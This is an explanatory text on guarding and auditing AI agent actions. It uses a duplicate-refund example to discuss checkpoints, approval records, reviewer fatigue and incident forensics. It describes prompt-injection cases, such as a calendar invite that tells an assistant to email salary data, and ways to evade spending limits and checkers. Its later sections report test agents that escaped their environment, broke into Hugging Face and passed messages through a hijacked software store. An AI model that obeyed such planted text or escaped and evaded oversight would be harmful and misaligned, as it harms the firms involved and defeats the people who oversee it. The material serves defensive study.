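| Place | What it can take into account | Whose refunds it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The whole conversation | The agent's, if the model complies | The model may ignore or misread them |
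| The software around the agent | The task, the plan and each tool call | The agent's | Misses calls that bypass this software |
| A gateway | The caller, the tool and the request | Those of anyone who connects through it | Misses direct connections |
| The billing program | The caller, the request and earlier payments | Everyone's | Has little information about the task |

An instruction such as "never refund more than $100 without approval" is still worth including, because it leaves fewer bad requests for the other checks to catch. But a model follows instructions only most of the time. Surapani and colleagues add that an instruction produces no evidence that a particular action was checked.

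A check in the software around the agent would have held the agent's request at 3:12, but not the nightly job's, because the job doesn't use that software. Neither does a clerk who enters a refund on the billing program's web page. A gateway would cover the job only if the job connected through it, and a job written years before the gateway probably wouldn't.

Clerks, agents and scheduled jobs reach the billing program by different routes, but all their payments go through it, so a check there covers all three. The firm could instead send everyone through the gateway and set the billing program to refuse other connections, but that refusal would also be a check at the billing program. If the nightly job sent refunds straight to the payment company, a check at the billing program would not cover them, so the check has to be in the last program the firm controls before the money leaves.

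Checking just before an action takes effect also leaves less time for its details to change. If an earlier checkpoint approves a refund to the customer's card and the agent then substitutes a different card, the billing program can still detect the change by comparing the payment it is about to make with the one Dana approved.

The billing program can't determine why someone wants a refund. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a hypothetical assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and then email it.

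Software around the agent can refuse both steps if it keeps track of the task and the source of each piece of text. The user asked only for a summary, and the request for an email came from an invitation. The email service receives a valid login and an outside address, so it must either block all outside emails or let this one through. But if the agent gets around the software that surrounds it, only the email service can still stop the email. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. For refunds, the software around the agent could look for requests that don't fit the task, while the billing program enforces limits that apply to everyone.

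### How well Aegis worked

Aegis, a program from Nian and colleagues, checks tool calls before they run. It extracts all the text from each call, scans it for signs of risk and applies the firm's rules.

In its developers' evaluation, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks before they had any effect. The attacks covered seven categories, including hidden instructions and attempts to steal data. Aegis also wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. An agent that made 30 tool calls to settle a complaint would be delayed by about a quarter of a second.

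These results are encouraging, but the test was small and the research group chose the attacks used to test its own tool. A tool that missed 6% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of blocking 48 in a row. Real attackers can also adapt, for example by rewording a blocked request until it passes.

The 1.2% error rate matters more as the number of calls grows. At 50,000 harmless calls a day, Aegis would wrongly stop 600, and reviewing each for one minute would take ten hours. If there were also ten real attacks that day and Aegis caught them all, they would make up less than 2% of the stopped calls. Reviewers might reasonably start to assume that every alert was false.

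Six errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. It could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.6%, or about 200 to 1,300 wrongful stops a day. The harmless calls were also fairly simple, such as database queries and file reads. Customers' complaints might contain more phrases that look risky, like "delete my account". A firm can measure its own rate by running new rules without enforcing them at first. AWS's gateway has a log-only mode that records the decision a rule would have produced.

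Aegis would not have stopped the second $180 payment, because the nightly job has no model and its requests don't pass through Aegis.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a rule language for the software around an agent. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. Their example asks the user to confirm any money transfer to someone outside the family. A version for refunds would be:

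```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger
  create_refund
check
  amount_above_100
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

A developer writes `amount_above_100` as a short function. When the agent proposes the $180 refund, AgentSpec pauses it and asks the user whether to proceed, so this language can express a hold directly. A rule can also stop the task, carry out a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the plan. The model may repeat its mistake, so a payment rule shouldn't rely on reconsideration.

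Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on coding agents, using 25 kinds of risky instruction. The agents tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports a rate above 90%, which fits these counts if one excludes two categories where the programs did not contain the requested flaw. Human reviewers then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

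In a test with simulated household robots, the rules eliminated every hazard in ten categories. Without the rules, the robots had carried out 79% of the dangerous instructions in the worst category, which covered breaking and dropping things. With the rules, the robots completed 54.3% of safe tasks, down from 58.6%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the test provides little evidence about risks that nobody anticipated.

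They also had OpenAI's o1, now an old model, write rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some were much too broad. When given a vague instruction not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Newer models would probably do better, but the instruction would still be vague. A rule that is too broad can prevent every violation while also blocking legitimate actions, as a ban on all refunds would.

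### SARC

SARC, Besanson's design, has checks before, during and after an action, and a fourth component that refers cases to people. Each rule must specify its source, what it tests, where the check happens and what happens if the check fails. "No refund above $100 without approval" would be a hard rule, which SARC checks before the payment. A target for total refunds per week could be a soft rule, which SARC checks afterwards, slowing the agent down if the total is too high.

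Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random starting points. SARC allowed no violations of hard rules when its checks were exact, and it reduced overruns of a soft limit by 89.5% compared with a system that had rules in code but no planned response to overruns.

The design nearly guarantees zero violations, since a program that correctly tests every action before it happens can't let a violation through. More usefully, Besanson also introduced errors into the checks and found that the remaining violations rose with the checker's error rate, not with the number of opportunities to break a rule. A firm that gives its agents more work therefore doesn't necessarily get more violations, if its checks are reliable and cover every route.

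### Ten refunds of $90

Suppose an agent gives one customer ten refunds of $90. Each is below the $100 limit, so the check allows them all, and the customer receives $900 without anyone's approval. The check has worked correctly, because the rule limits the size of each refund, not the total.

Dogwood can add up earlier requests. The firm could add this condition to the rule that permits small refunds:

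```
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
  (sum refund for (refund: Long), (t: Timepoint).
   where (formerly within 24h
     (AgentCore::Action::"Billing___create_refund"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.customer: context.input.customer,
        input.amount: refund
      } && tp(t)))) == spent && spent <= 100
}
```

The total includes the current request, so the first refund brings it to $90 and passes. The second would bring it to $180, so the agent needs approval. Dana's approved refund of $180 can still go through because the approval rule permits it separately.

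The condition adds up requested refunds, not completed ones, which prevents an agent from evading the limit by sending several refunds at once. InfoQ (2026) describes an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has settled. A limit that counts only completed transfers would miss all three. However, counting requests also includes refunds that later fail, so a customer whose first refund failed might have to wait for approval.

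This limit is still weak, because the gateway adds up requests only within one session and the caller chooses the session identifier. AWS warns that a caller determined to get around the limit can reset the count by starting a new session. The longest period a condition can cover is 24 hours, so an agent could also pay $90 a day for ten days.

The billing program is a better place to keep the total because it has a record of every refund to the customer, whether a clerk, an agent or a job requested it, and can add them up over a month or a year. It should reserve each amount against the limit before paying, so that simultaneous requests can't all use the same remaining allowance.

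Information is much harder to add up than money because there is no obvious number to total. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could infer relationships that none of these sources reveals alone, even though each lookup may be permitted. They found no mechanism that restricts the total information an agent can learn to what its task requires.

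### Rules that depend on meaning

Some rules can't be written as checks on amounts and names, such as a ban on emails that could identify a customer. AWS's gateway can block a draft that contains an account number, but it would let through one that mentions "the only dentist in the village".

A common approach uses fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that has 170 rules, looks for seven multi-step attack patterns, and consults a model only when a case is ambiguous. The fixed rules take less than a millisecond, and most calls avoid the much slower model.

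Agent-Sentry, another system of this kind, first compares an agent's actions with its normal behaviour and checks sensitive values, then has a model review unclear cases. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in two benchmarks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. At that rate, a firm with 1,000 harmless runs a day would have about 49 of them wrongly stopped. The reviewing model can make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if it reads the text that misled the agent.

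A firm can sometimes check where an instruction came from instead of what it means. In the example with the calendar invitation, the software can refuse to send the email because the user never asked for one and the instruction came from an outside document. It doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack. A rule that no outside document may trigger an external email is much easier to check than one that forbids following malicious instructions. But the rule will also block some legitimate emails, such as replies to invitations that ask for one, so the firm needs a way for a person to release them.

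### When the checker fails

A checker can crash, lose its connection or take too long, so the firm has to decide in advance whether actions should then stop or continue. If they continue, an attacker can get around the rules by overloading the checker. If they stop, a fault in one program can halt the whole firm's work.

Whether an agent continues or waits should depend on the action. When Dana's agent looks up the public returns policy, it can continue, because a mistake would do little harm. Refunds should wait, because a customer can usually tolerate an hour's delay and an unapproved payment may be hard to recover.

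Stopping isn't always safe. In the driving tests by Wang and colleagues, a rule that o1 wrote made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule slowed it smoothly or let it overtake. Systems that control vehicles or machinery need a planned response to a failed check, because refusing the next command could cause an accident.

The firm also has to plan how work resumes after an outage. Refunds that were waiting will go out when the checker returns, and clerks may have submitted some of them again in the meantime. If each refund keeps one identifier through all its attempts, the billing program can detect the duplicates. Otherwise, the outage could cause the double payments that the check was meant to prevent.

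Restarting can also erase the history that a rule depends on. If someone changes a history-based rule in AWS's gateway, the gateway ends the open sessions, and each new session starts with an empty history. AWS does this to avoid judging old events by new rules. But Dana's approval from a minute earlier would no longer count, and the running total of small refunds would return to zero. The agent could then pay the same customer another $90 without approval. A total kept in the billing program's own records would not be reset.

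If the firm lets some actions continue unchecked, the audit trail should mark each one as unchecked. Otherwise, an investigator could assume they had passed a check.

### Whether blocking matters more than auditing

Nian and colleagues consider the objection that blocking bad actions matters more than auditing them later. This is clearly true for irreversible actions. If an email reveals a customer's medical history, for example, a later audit can't undo the disclosure.

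But an enforcement point can apply only the rules that someone has written. Version 1 of the refund rule didn't mention resubmissions, so even a flawless check against it might have allowed the second payment. The firm could write a better rule only after finding out what went wrong, which required records.

Nian and colleagues reply that blocking and auditing support each other. A blocked action still needs an explanation, and if a person overrides a block, the firm needs to know who did it. An enforcement point can record this easily because it has the caller, the request, the rule and the decision together before the action takes effect. An investigator with ordinary logs would have to piece them together afterwards.

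This is a good argument for combining the two, but enforcement doesn't automatically produce good records. Nian and colleagues themselves note that AgentSpec keeps the history of a run in memory and saves no lasting audit record. Aegis does save one, but the delegation chain in it is incomplete. Its decision to allow a refund also doesn't prove that the refund was paid.

The billing program can fill most of these gaps because every refund passes through it and it can save the payment company's response with the decision. If Dana's firm can build only one enforcement point for refunds, that point should be in the billing program and should record refusals as well as payments.

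## Recording human approvals and shared work

When the billing program holds a refund, someone has to decide whether to release it, and the firm may later need to prove what that person agreed to. A log line such as `15:13 dana approves $180 refund` is weak proof because it leaves out the payee and what Dana saw, and it could equally describe another $180 refund.

### What the record must hold

Under version 2 of the refund rule, a full record of Dana's approval would look something like this:

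| Field | Dana's approval | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Dana, through Dana's own login | The agent might have answered its own request |
| What the screen showed | The amount, card and invoice, and the agent's explanation | Nobody can tell whether Dana could have spotted a mistake |
| Exact action | Refund $180 on invoice 4471 to the original card | The approval could fit another payment |
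| Policy version | Refund rule, version 2 | An auditor might apply the wrong rule |
| Answer and time | Request shown at 3:12 p.m., accepted at 3:13 | A closed window could pass for a decision |
| Expiry | 3:28 p.m. | The agent could use the approval days later |
| Use | Used once, at 3:14 p.m. | A second payment could rely on it |

A firm could easily forget to save what the screen showed, because the payment goes through without that record. The model often writes the description that the reviewer reads, so a dangerous command can appear with a reassuring explanation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore puts the harness's own warning first, in a separate labelled row. The record should also keep the two texts separate, so that an investigator can tell whether the agent's wording misled Dana.

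The record should also distinguish a person's decision from a standing permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If an action runs under a setting like that, the log should name the setting and whoever created it, because an entry marked "approved" would suggest that someone had looked at that action.

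### One approval for one refund

A firm can ask for this approval through the July 2026 version of MCP, in which the application repeats a call once the user has answered. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives an example that asks "Delete 3 files?" Adapted for the refund, it would look like this:

```
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
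    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Refund $180 on invoice 4471 to the original card?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "confirmed": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["confirmed"]
        }
      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "(protected data)"
}
```

The original question, "Delete 3 files?", doesn't name the files, so a user could agree to it without knowing which ones would be deleted. The adapted question avoids this problem.

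The `requestState` field holds whatever the server needs to resume the call. The application has to return it unchanged, but a compromised application might not. In Körbächer's example, an attacker edits unprotected state so that the server skips the confirmation and deletes a different file. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to protect this data against tampering whenever it affects authorization. To bind Dana's approval to one refund, the billing server could work like this:

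1. It calculates a hash of the tool name, invoice number, amount and payee.
2. It puts the hash in the protected state, with Dana's identity, an expiry time and a new approval number.
3. When the call comes back with Dana's answer, it checks that the state is intact, unexpired and presented on Dana's behalf.
4. It hashes the details of the repeated call and compares the result with the saved hash.
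5. It marks the approval number as used, and only then pays.

If the agent changes $180 to $1,800 after Dana accepts, the hashes differ and the server refuses. But if the agent sends the same $180 refund twice, both calls produce the same hash and pass the first four steps. Model Context Protocol warns that these checks don't guarantee single use, so the server has to enforce it. The server must check that the approval number is unused and mark it as used in a single database operation, or two simultaneous calls could both be accepted.

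The billing program couldn't use MCP to ask Dana about the nightly job's payment, because the new rules let a server prompt a user only while it is handling a request from that user's application. The held payment would have to go into a review queue.

The server also has to interpret the answer correctly. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) separates "accept", "decline" and "cancel", where "cancel" covers closing the window or a page that fails to load. Software can still confuse them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a program that restarted while a request was open. It sent "cancel" as it closed, and the system treated this as a refusal. In the refund form, Dana could also submit "accept" with the `confirmed` box set to false, so the server has to check both the answer and the box.

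None of these checks proves that Dana answered, because the application relays the answer, and a faulty one could return "accept" without showing Dana anything. MCP's URL mode avoids this by sending Dana to a web page outside the application, where the billing program could ask Dana to log in and confirm. In this mode, "accept" means only that Dana agreed to open the page, so the approval the firm should log is Dana's confirmation on the page.

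### How often people approve, and what they miss

A record of an approval doesn't show that the approver was paying attention. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that rate could be reasonable. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

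Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Still, the gap is large, and only six testers caught a command that the automated check allowed.

People did better in a simulation of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve or deny every action allowed 94% of the requested actions but only 40% of the seven that went too far, so they weren't approving everything automatically. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

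Another group in Yan's experiment first wrote rules to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants reported feeling in control under every design. But some of the approvals may have been sensible. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which they might well have wanted.

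Better information helps people catch bad requests. In an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor summary totals only, but hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the file. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows what is in the file. The volunteers saw one of four screens:

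| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

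Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but the groups were too small to be sure. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so people who rarely see an unsafe one might do worse.

Reviewers can also be confident and wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, which makes this overconfidence especially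 worrying.

### Five hours of review a day

The firm in the earlier example, whose checker wrongly stopped 600 calls a day, would need five hours a day to review them at 30 seconds each. Thirty seconds is realistic, since Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about that long with the two most informative screens. If the screen showed only a short description, the reviews might take less than three hours, but reviewers would probably catch fewer bad requests.

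If ten real attacks arrived among the 600 harmless calls, reviewers with the error rates for the best screen would let two or three attacks through and refuse about 85 harmless calls. If they became as careless as Anthropic's testers were after 50 prompts, they might let nine or ten through. Limiting each reviewer to 50 decisions a day would take 12 people. That limit is a guess, since nobody knows whether clerks tire at the same rate as testers in a coding session.

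Sending more actions to a tired reviewer may make the firm less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one bad request among dozens of routine ones. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it shows a risk to watch for, not how real reviewers behave.

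The best way to reduce the approval load is to stop asking people to approve actions that are harmless or easy to undo. The firm could also ask them to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were presumably about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read plans. A payment should still get its own approval, unless the plan states the exact amount and payee.

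### Work that a person and an agent share

A reviewer sometimes changes an action before approving it. Suppose the agent proposes $180 and Dana reduces it to $150. If the log has only the final request, it looks as though the agent proposed $150 and Dana agreed. The firm should save the original proposal, Dana's change and the final request. The changed request also needs a new hash, because the approval has to match what the billing program will pay.

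Dana might instead reject the proposal and enter the refund by hand. The billing log would correctly list Dana, but an investigator wouldn't know that the amount came from the agent's misreading of an invoice. If the refund form carries over the agent's proposal number, the firm can still connect the refund to the proposal.

Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a coding agent writes 40 lines to fix the nightly job, and a developer then rewrites ten of them. Programmers save such changes in commits, and there are three main ways to mark the agent's part:

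| Method | What it records | What it loses when a person edits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of the commit message | An agent contributed to this commit | Which lines the agent wrote and which the developer changed |
| Project rule | What contributors must disclose, or may not submit | Anything they don't disclose |
| Line-level provenance | Which agent run produced each line | The origin of lines that someone retypes, moves or heavily rewrites |

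A commit trailer such as `Co-authored-by: coding-agent` is easy to add and stays with the code, but it is the same whether the agent wrote one line or all 40. It can also disappear when a developer combines several commits and writes a new message.

Open-source projects have different rules on AI-generated contributions. Gentoo Linux banned them in 2024, while the Linux kernel project accepts them if a person takes responsibility by signing off. A ban is hard to enforce because finished code often doesn't show how it was written. The kernel's approach gives the project someone to question, although a sign-off doesn't prove that the person understood the code.

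Line-level records give the most detail and are the easiest to break. If the developer runs a tool that reformats the file, an ordinary version history may attribute all 40 lines to the developer. Provenance software can try to match the old lines to the new ones, but it needs a rule for how much editing makes a line the developer's own. Saving the agent's original version avoids the need for that rule, because anyone can compare it with the final code later.

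These records are also of little help in finding out who caused a bug. If the agent wrote 39 lines correctly and the developer introduced a bug by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the last one, the records would still attribute almost all the code to the agent. For the nightly job, knowing who reviewed the retry rule and which tests they ran would be more useful than knowing what percentage of the code an agent wrote.

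### Approval records also monitor employees

The data that shows whether Dana had time to read a request also shows how fast Dana works, how often Dana refuses requests and when Dana takes breaks. A manager could use it to rank clerks. That would be unfair to whoever handles the hardest complaints, and it could make reviews worse, because a clerk with a speed target has a reason to click "Approve".

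More intrusive monitoring may not help either. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart activity, breathing, typing and cursor movements. Gaze didn't reliably predict whether someone would catch a defect, and the heart and breathing data didn't distinguish successes from failures. People who fixed the hidden defects spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. Software that rewards constant activity could therefore penalise the most careful reviewers.

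The GDPR generally requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to reuse it for incompatible ones. Dana's firm could apply this by keeping two sets of records. The firm needs to keep Dana's name on the approval for as long as someone might dispute the payment. It could store the timing data separately under a random code and delete it after a few weeks. Managers would see averages for the whole queue, and only someone investigating a particular payment could link the code to Dana.

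To find out whether reviews work, the firm could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful reviewer should refuse, much as Anthropic did. It should tell staff about the tests and report results for the group. If most clerks miss the test, the problem is probably a poor screen or too many requests, which singling out individuals would not fix.

### Does approval just shift the blame?

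A firm could add an approval step mainly to have someone to blame. The agent proposes a command that few people could evaluate, an employee clicks "Approve", and the log records the employee as the approver. Amazon called the December 2025 disruption "user error", which shows how readily a company can blame a failure on the user.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script does.

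If about 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, it makes little sense to treat one employee's approval as unusual carelessness. After an incident, a firm could run the same test by showing the original screen to several other clerks who don't know what happened. If most of them also approve, the fault lies mainly with the screen or the workload. The firm can run this test only if it saved what the screen showed, so a detailed record can protect the reviewer as well as incriminate them.

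But the objection doesn't justify removing approvals altogether. Yan's participants blocked most of the unrequested actions when they had to decide on each one, and the volunteers in the invoice experiment caught many more unsafe requests when they could see the relevant facts. An approval is meaningful if the reviewer can see what the action will do, knows enough to judge it and has time to think. The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being punished for the delay, and refusing must stop the action.

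By that standard, Dana's approval of the first refund could be meaningful. Dana knew the complaint, could compare the amount with the invoice and could have said no. Dana had no such chance with the second payment, because nothing on the screen showed that a nightly job might send the money again. The approval record therefore gives the firm no good reason to blame Dana for the extra $180, whoever is legally responsible for it.

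## Investigating an incident and assigning responsibility

Clearing Dana still leaves the firm to find out why the customer got $180 twice. Suppose its records are reasonably good: the agent and the nightly job have their own identities, the job's trace links back to the first payment, and nobody who maintains either program can edit the audit trail. The investigation could then go in this order:

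1. Preserve the records.
2. Put the events from every system into one timeline.
3. Correct the clocks.
4. Recover the delegation chain behind each payment.
5. Test each payment against the rules in force that day.
6. Ask which changes would have prevented the outcome.
7. Assign responsibility.
8. Notify the people affected.

The firm should pause the nightly job before its next run and tell the customer as soon as it confirms the duplicate, even if it doesn't yet know who was at fault.

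### Preserving the records

The investigator should start with the records that will disappear first. The retry queue may empty that night, and the model provider may delete its copy of the agent's prompts after 30 days. The investigator suspends automatic deletion, copies the records, saves a hash of each copy, and notes who made the copy. The copies should include the job's code and the refund rule as they were that night, because a developer who fixes the job in the morning could overwrite the best evidence.

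Repairs often destroy evidence. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over an internal software store and used it to exchange messages. When the company took the store offline on 5 July, it preserved the storage first, according to its technical report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company then rebuilt the store, which cleared the agents' messages as a side effect. Without the preserved copy, the repair could have erased much of what the agents had written to each other.

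### One timeline, one clock

Records from different systems rarely agree exactly on the time. Suppose the programs inside Dana's firm share a clock, but the payment company's clock is slow. The firm can measure the difference using any ordinary payment from the same afternoon for which both companies logged the request and the reply:

θ = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) ÷ 2

The billing program sends the request at t₁ and receives the reply at t₄, both by its own clock. The payment company receives the request at t₂ and replies at t₃, both by its own clock. If t₁ is 15:10:00.0, t₂ is 15:08:00.2, t₃ is 15:08:01.2 and t₄ is 15:10:01.4, then the offset θ is (−119.8 − 120.2) ÷ 2, or −120 seconds, so the payment company's clock is two minutes behind the billing program's. The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, but the two messages spent a total of only 0.4 seconds in transit,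 so the result can't be off by more than 0.2 seconds.

With that correction, the timeline looks like this:

| Source | Recorded time | Corrected time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support application | 15:13:10 | 15:13:10 | Dana approves the refund |
| Billing program | 15:14:05 | 15:14:05 | Sends the refund to the payment company |
| Billing program | 15:14:35 | 15:14:35 | Stops waiting, marks the refund as failed and queues it |
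| Payment company | 15:12:50 | 15:14:50 | Pays $180 and sends a confirmation |
| Nightly job | 23:30:02 | 23:30:02 | Resubmits the refund |
| Payment company | 23:28:04 | 23:30:04 | Pays $180 again |

This mostly explains the incident. The first payment succeeded, but its confirmation arrived 15 seconds after the billing program had timed out. The program treated the lack of a reply as non-payment, and the nightly job relied on that result.

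Without the correction, the first payment would have appeared to go out at 15:12:50, 20 seconds before Dana approved it. An investigator might have concluded that the agent had bypassed the approval rule.

### The delegation chain and the rules

The first payment leads back through the billing program and the refund agent to Dana. The agent's trace contains one refund call, and the billing program received only one request from the agent. The second payment leads back to the nightly job, which acted on its own behalf, and then to the team registered as the job's owner. The job's trace links to the first payment, so the second payment was a resubmission and not another clerk's refund.

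The first payment complied with version 1 of the refund rule, which was in force that night. Version 1 doesn't mention resubmissions, so even complete records can't show whether the second payment complied. The investigator should report that the rule was unclear.

### What would have prevented the second payment

The investigator can now take each event or design choice and ask whether the second payment would still have happened without it:

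| Change | Second payment? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never requests a refund | No | The customer would not have received the money owed, so this is not a fix |
| Dana refuses the refund | No | The same |
| The billing program waits 60 seconds instead of 30 | No | Helps this time, but a later confirmation could still be too slow |
| The job asks the payment company what happened before resubmitting | No | A sound fix |
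| Both attempts carry the same key | No | A sound fix |
| The agent uses a better model | Yes | Irrelevant to this fault |
| The agent and the job share an account | Yes | The payment is the same, but the investigation is much harder |

The key in the fifth row is usually called an idempotency key. It is a unique code that the billing program creates for the refund and sends with the first attempt. If the nightly job resubmits the refund, it sends the same key, so the payment company can see that it has already paid and return the original result without paying again. At Dana's firm, the job sent no key, so the payment company could not tell a repeat from a new refund. The same problem would have occurred if the job had created a new key for each attempt.

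The firm can test this explanation by running the job again, though the same test would have proved little about an agent. It sets up a simulated payment company that pays at once but confirms 45 seconds later. If the job always pays twice without a key and always pays once with one, the firm can be fairly confident it has found the fault. It should then check every other payment the job has resubmitted, because other customers were probably affected too.

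### How a shared account would have blamed the agent

Suppose the firm had only this:

```
15:14 refund $180 by billing-service
23:30 refund $180 by billing-service
```

Everyone knows that the agent requested a $180 refund on this invoice and that it uses the `billing-service` account. The log appears to show it requesting the refund twice. The agent is also the newest and least predictable part of the system, and 50 replays without a duplicate request wouldn't rule it out as the cause. A careful engineer might notice that 23:30 is when the nightly job runs, but someone who didn't know about the job would probably blame the agent.

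The firm would then switch the agent off or rewrite its instructions. Neither would fix the job, which would still pay customers twice whenever a confirmation was slow. If the duplicates continued after the agent was switched off, the firm would at least learn that it had been wrong to blame the agent.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An investigation is much harder when several companies hold the records. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on a log of more than 17,000 events. By then the company had informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents ran on.

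Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to its forensic summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It used the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with logs from its own platform. It had outside logs to work with only because it retrieved some of them while stopping the intrusion.

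Hugging Face could list thousands of actions but couldn't tell who was running the agents. OpenAI was running them in an internal test of hacking ability, but didn't realise that they had left the test environment and broken into another company. The two companies were even in contact about the intrusion on 17 July, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and wanted to know whether its data was safe.

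A seemingly unrelated security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to the source of the intrusion. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Together these matches were convincing, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

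That was five days after the first disclosure and eight days after the last recovered action. The public account was still incomplete. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly when the company had realised. The technical report gave the date a month later.

A shared identifier would have helped here, as it would for the refund, but agents that have escaped from a test are unlikely to carry one. Without one, companies have to rely on details such as server names and credentials, and on knowing whom to call. OpenAI had also made its part of the investigation harder, because many of its test agents shared a credential for the software store.

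Hugging Face used language models to sort through the log in hours instead of the usual days. But the first models it tried, which were Anthropic's according to Forlini, refused to process much of the material because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A firm that plans to use a model in an investigation should first test it on realistic records.

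### The access that outsiders need

OpenAI investigated its own agents, so outsiders had good reason to want a second opinion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a proposal on 28 July for how independent researchers could provide one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR considers necessary:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
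- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events
- interviews with staff
- the ability to search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to find out how often similar behaviour occurred in training

For a deeper investigation, METR would also remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. It acknowledges that all this could take weeks or months.

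The investigators from METR and Redwood Research got useful but narrower access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information, although the investigators say the text notes any redaction important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident. The team took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the team valued at roughly $400,000.

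The first visit lasted two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice, the second time to supply a fuller set of transcripts after the team had pointed out gaps. The team still had far too much to read, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Some of the transcripts also contained falsified commands. The findings are the best independent account available, but they don't establish whether people at OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

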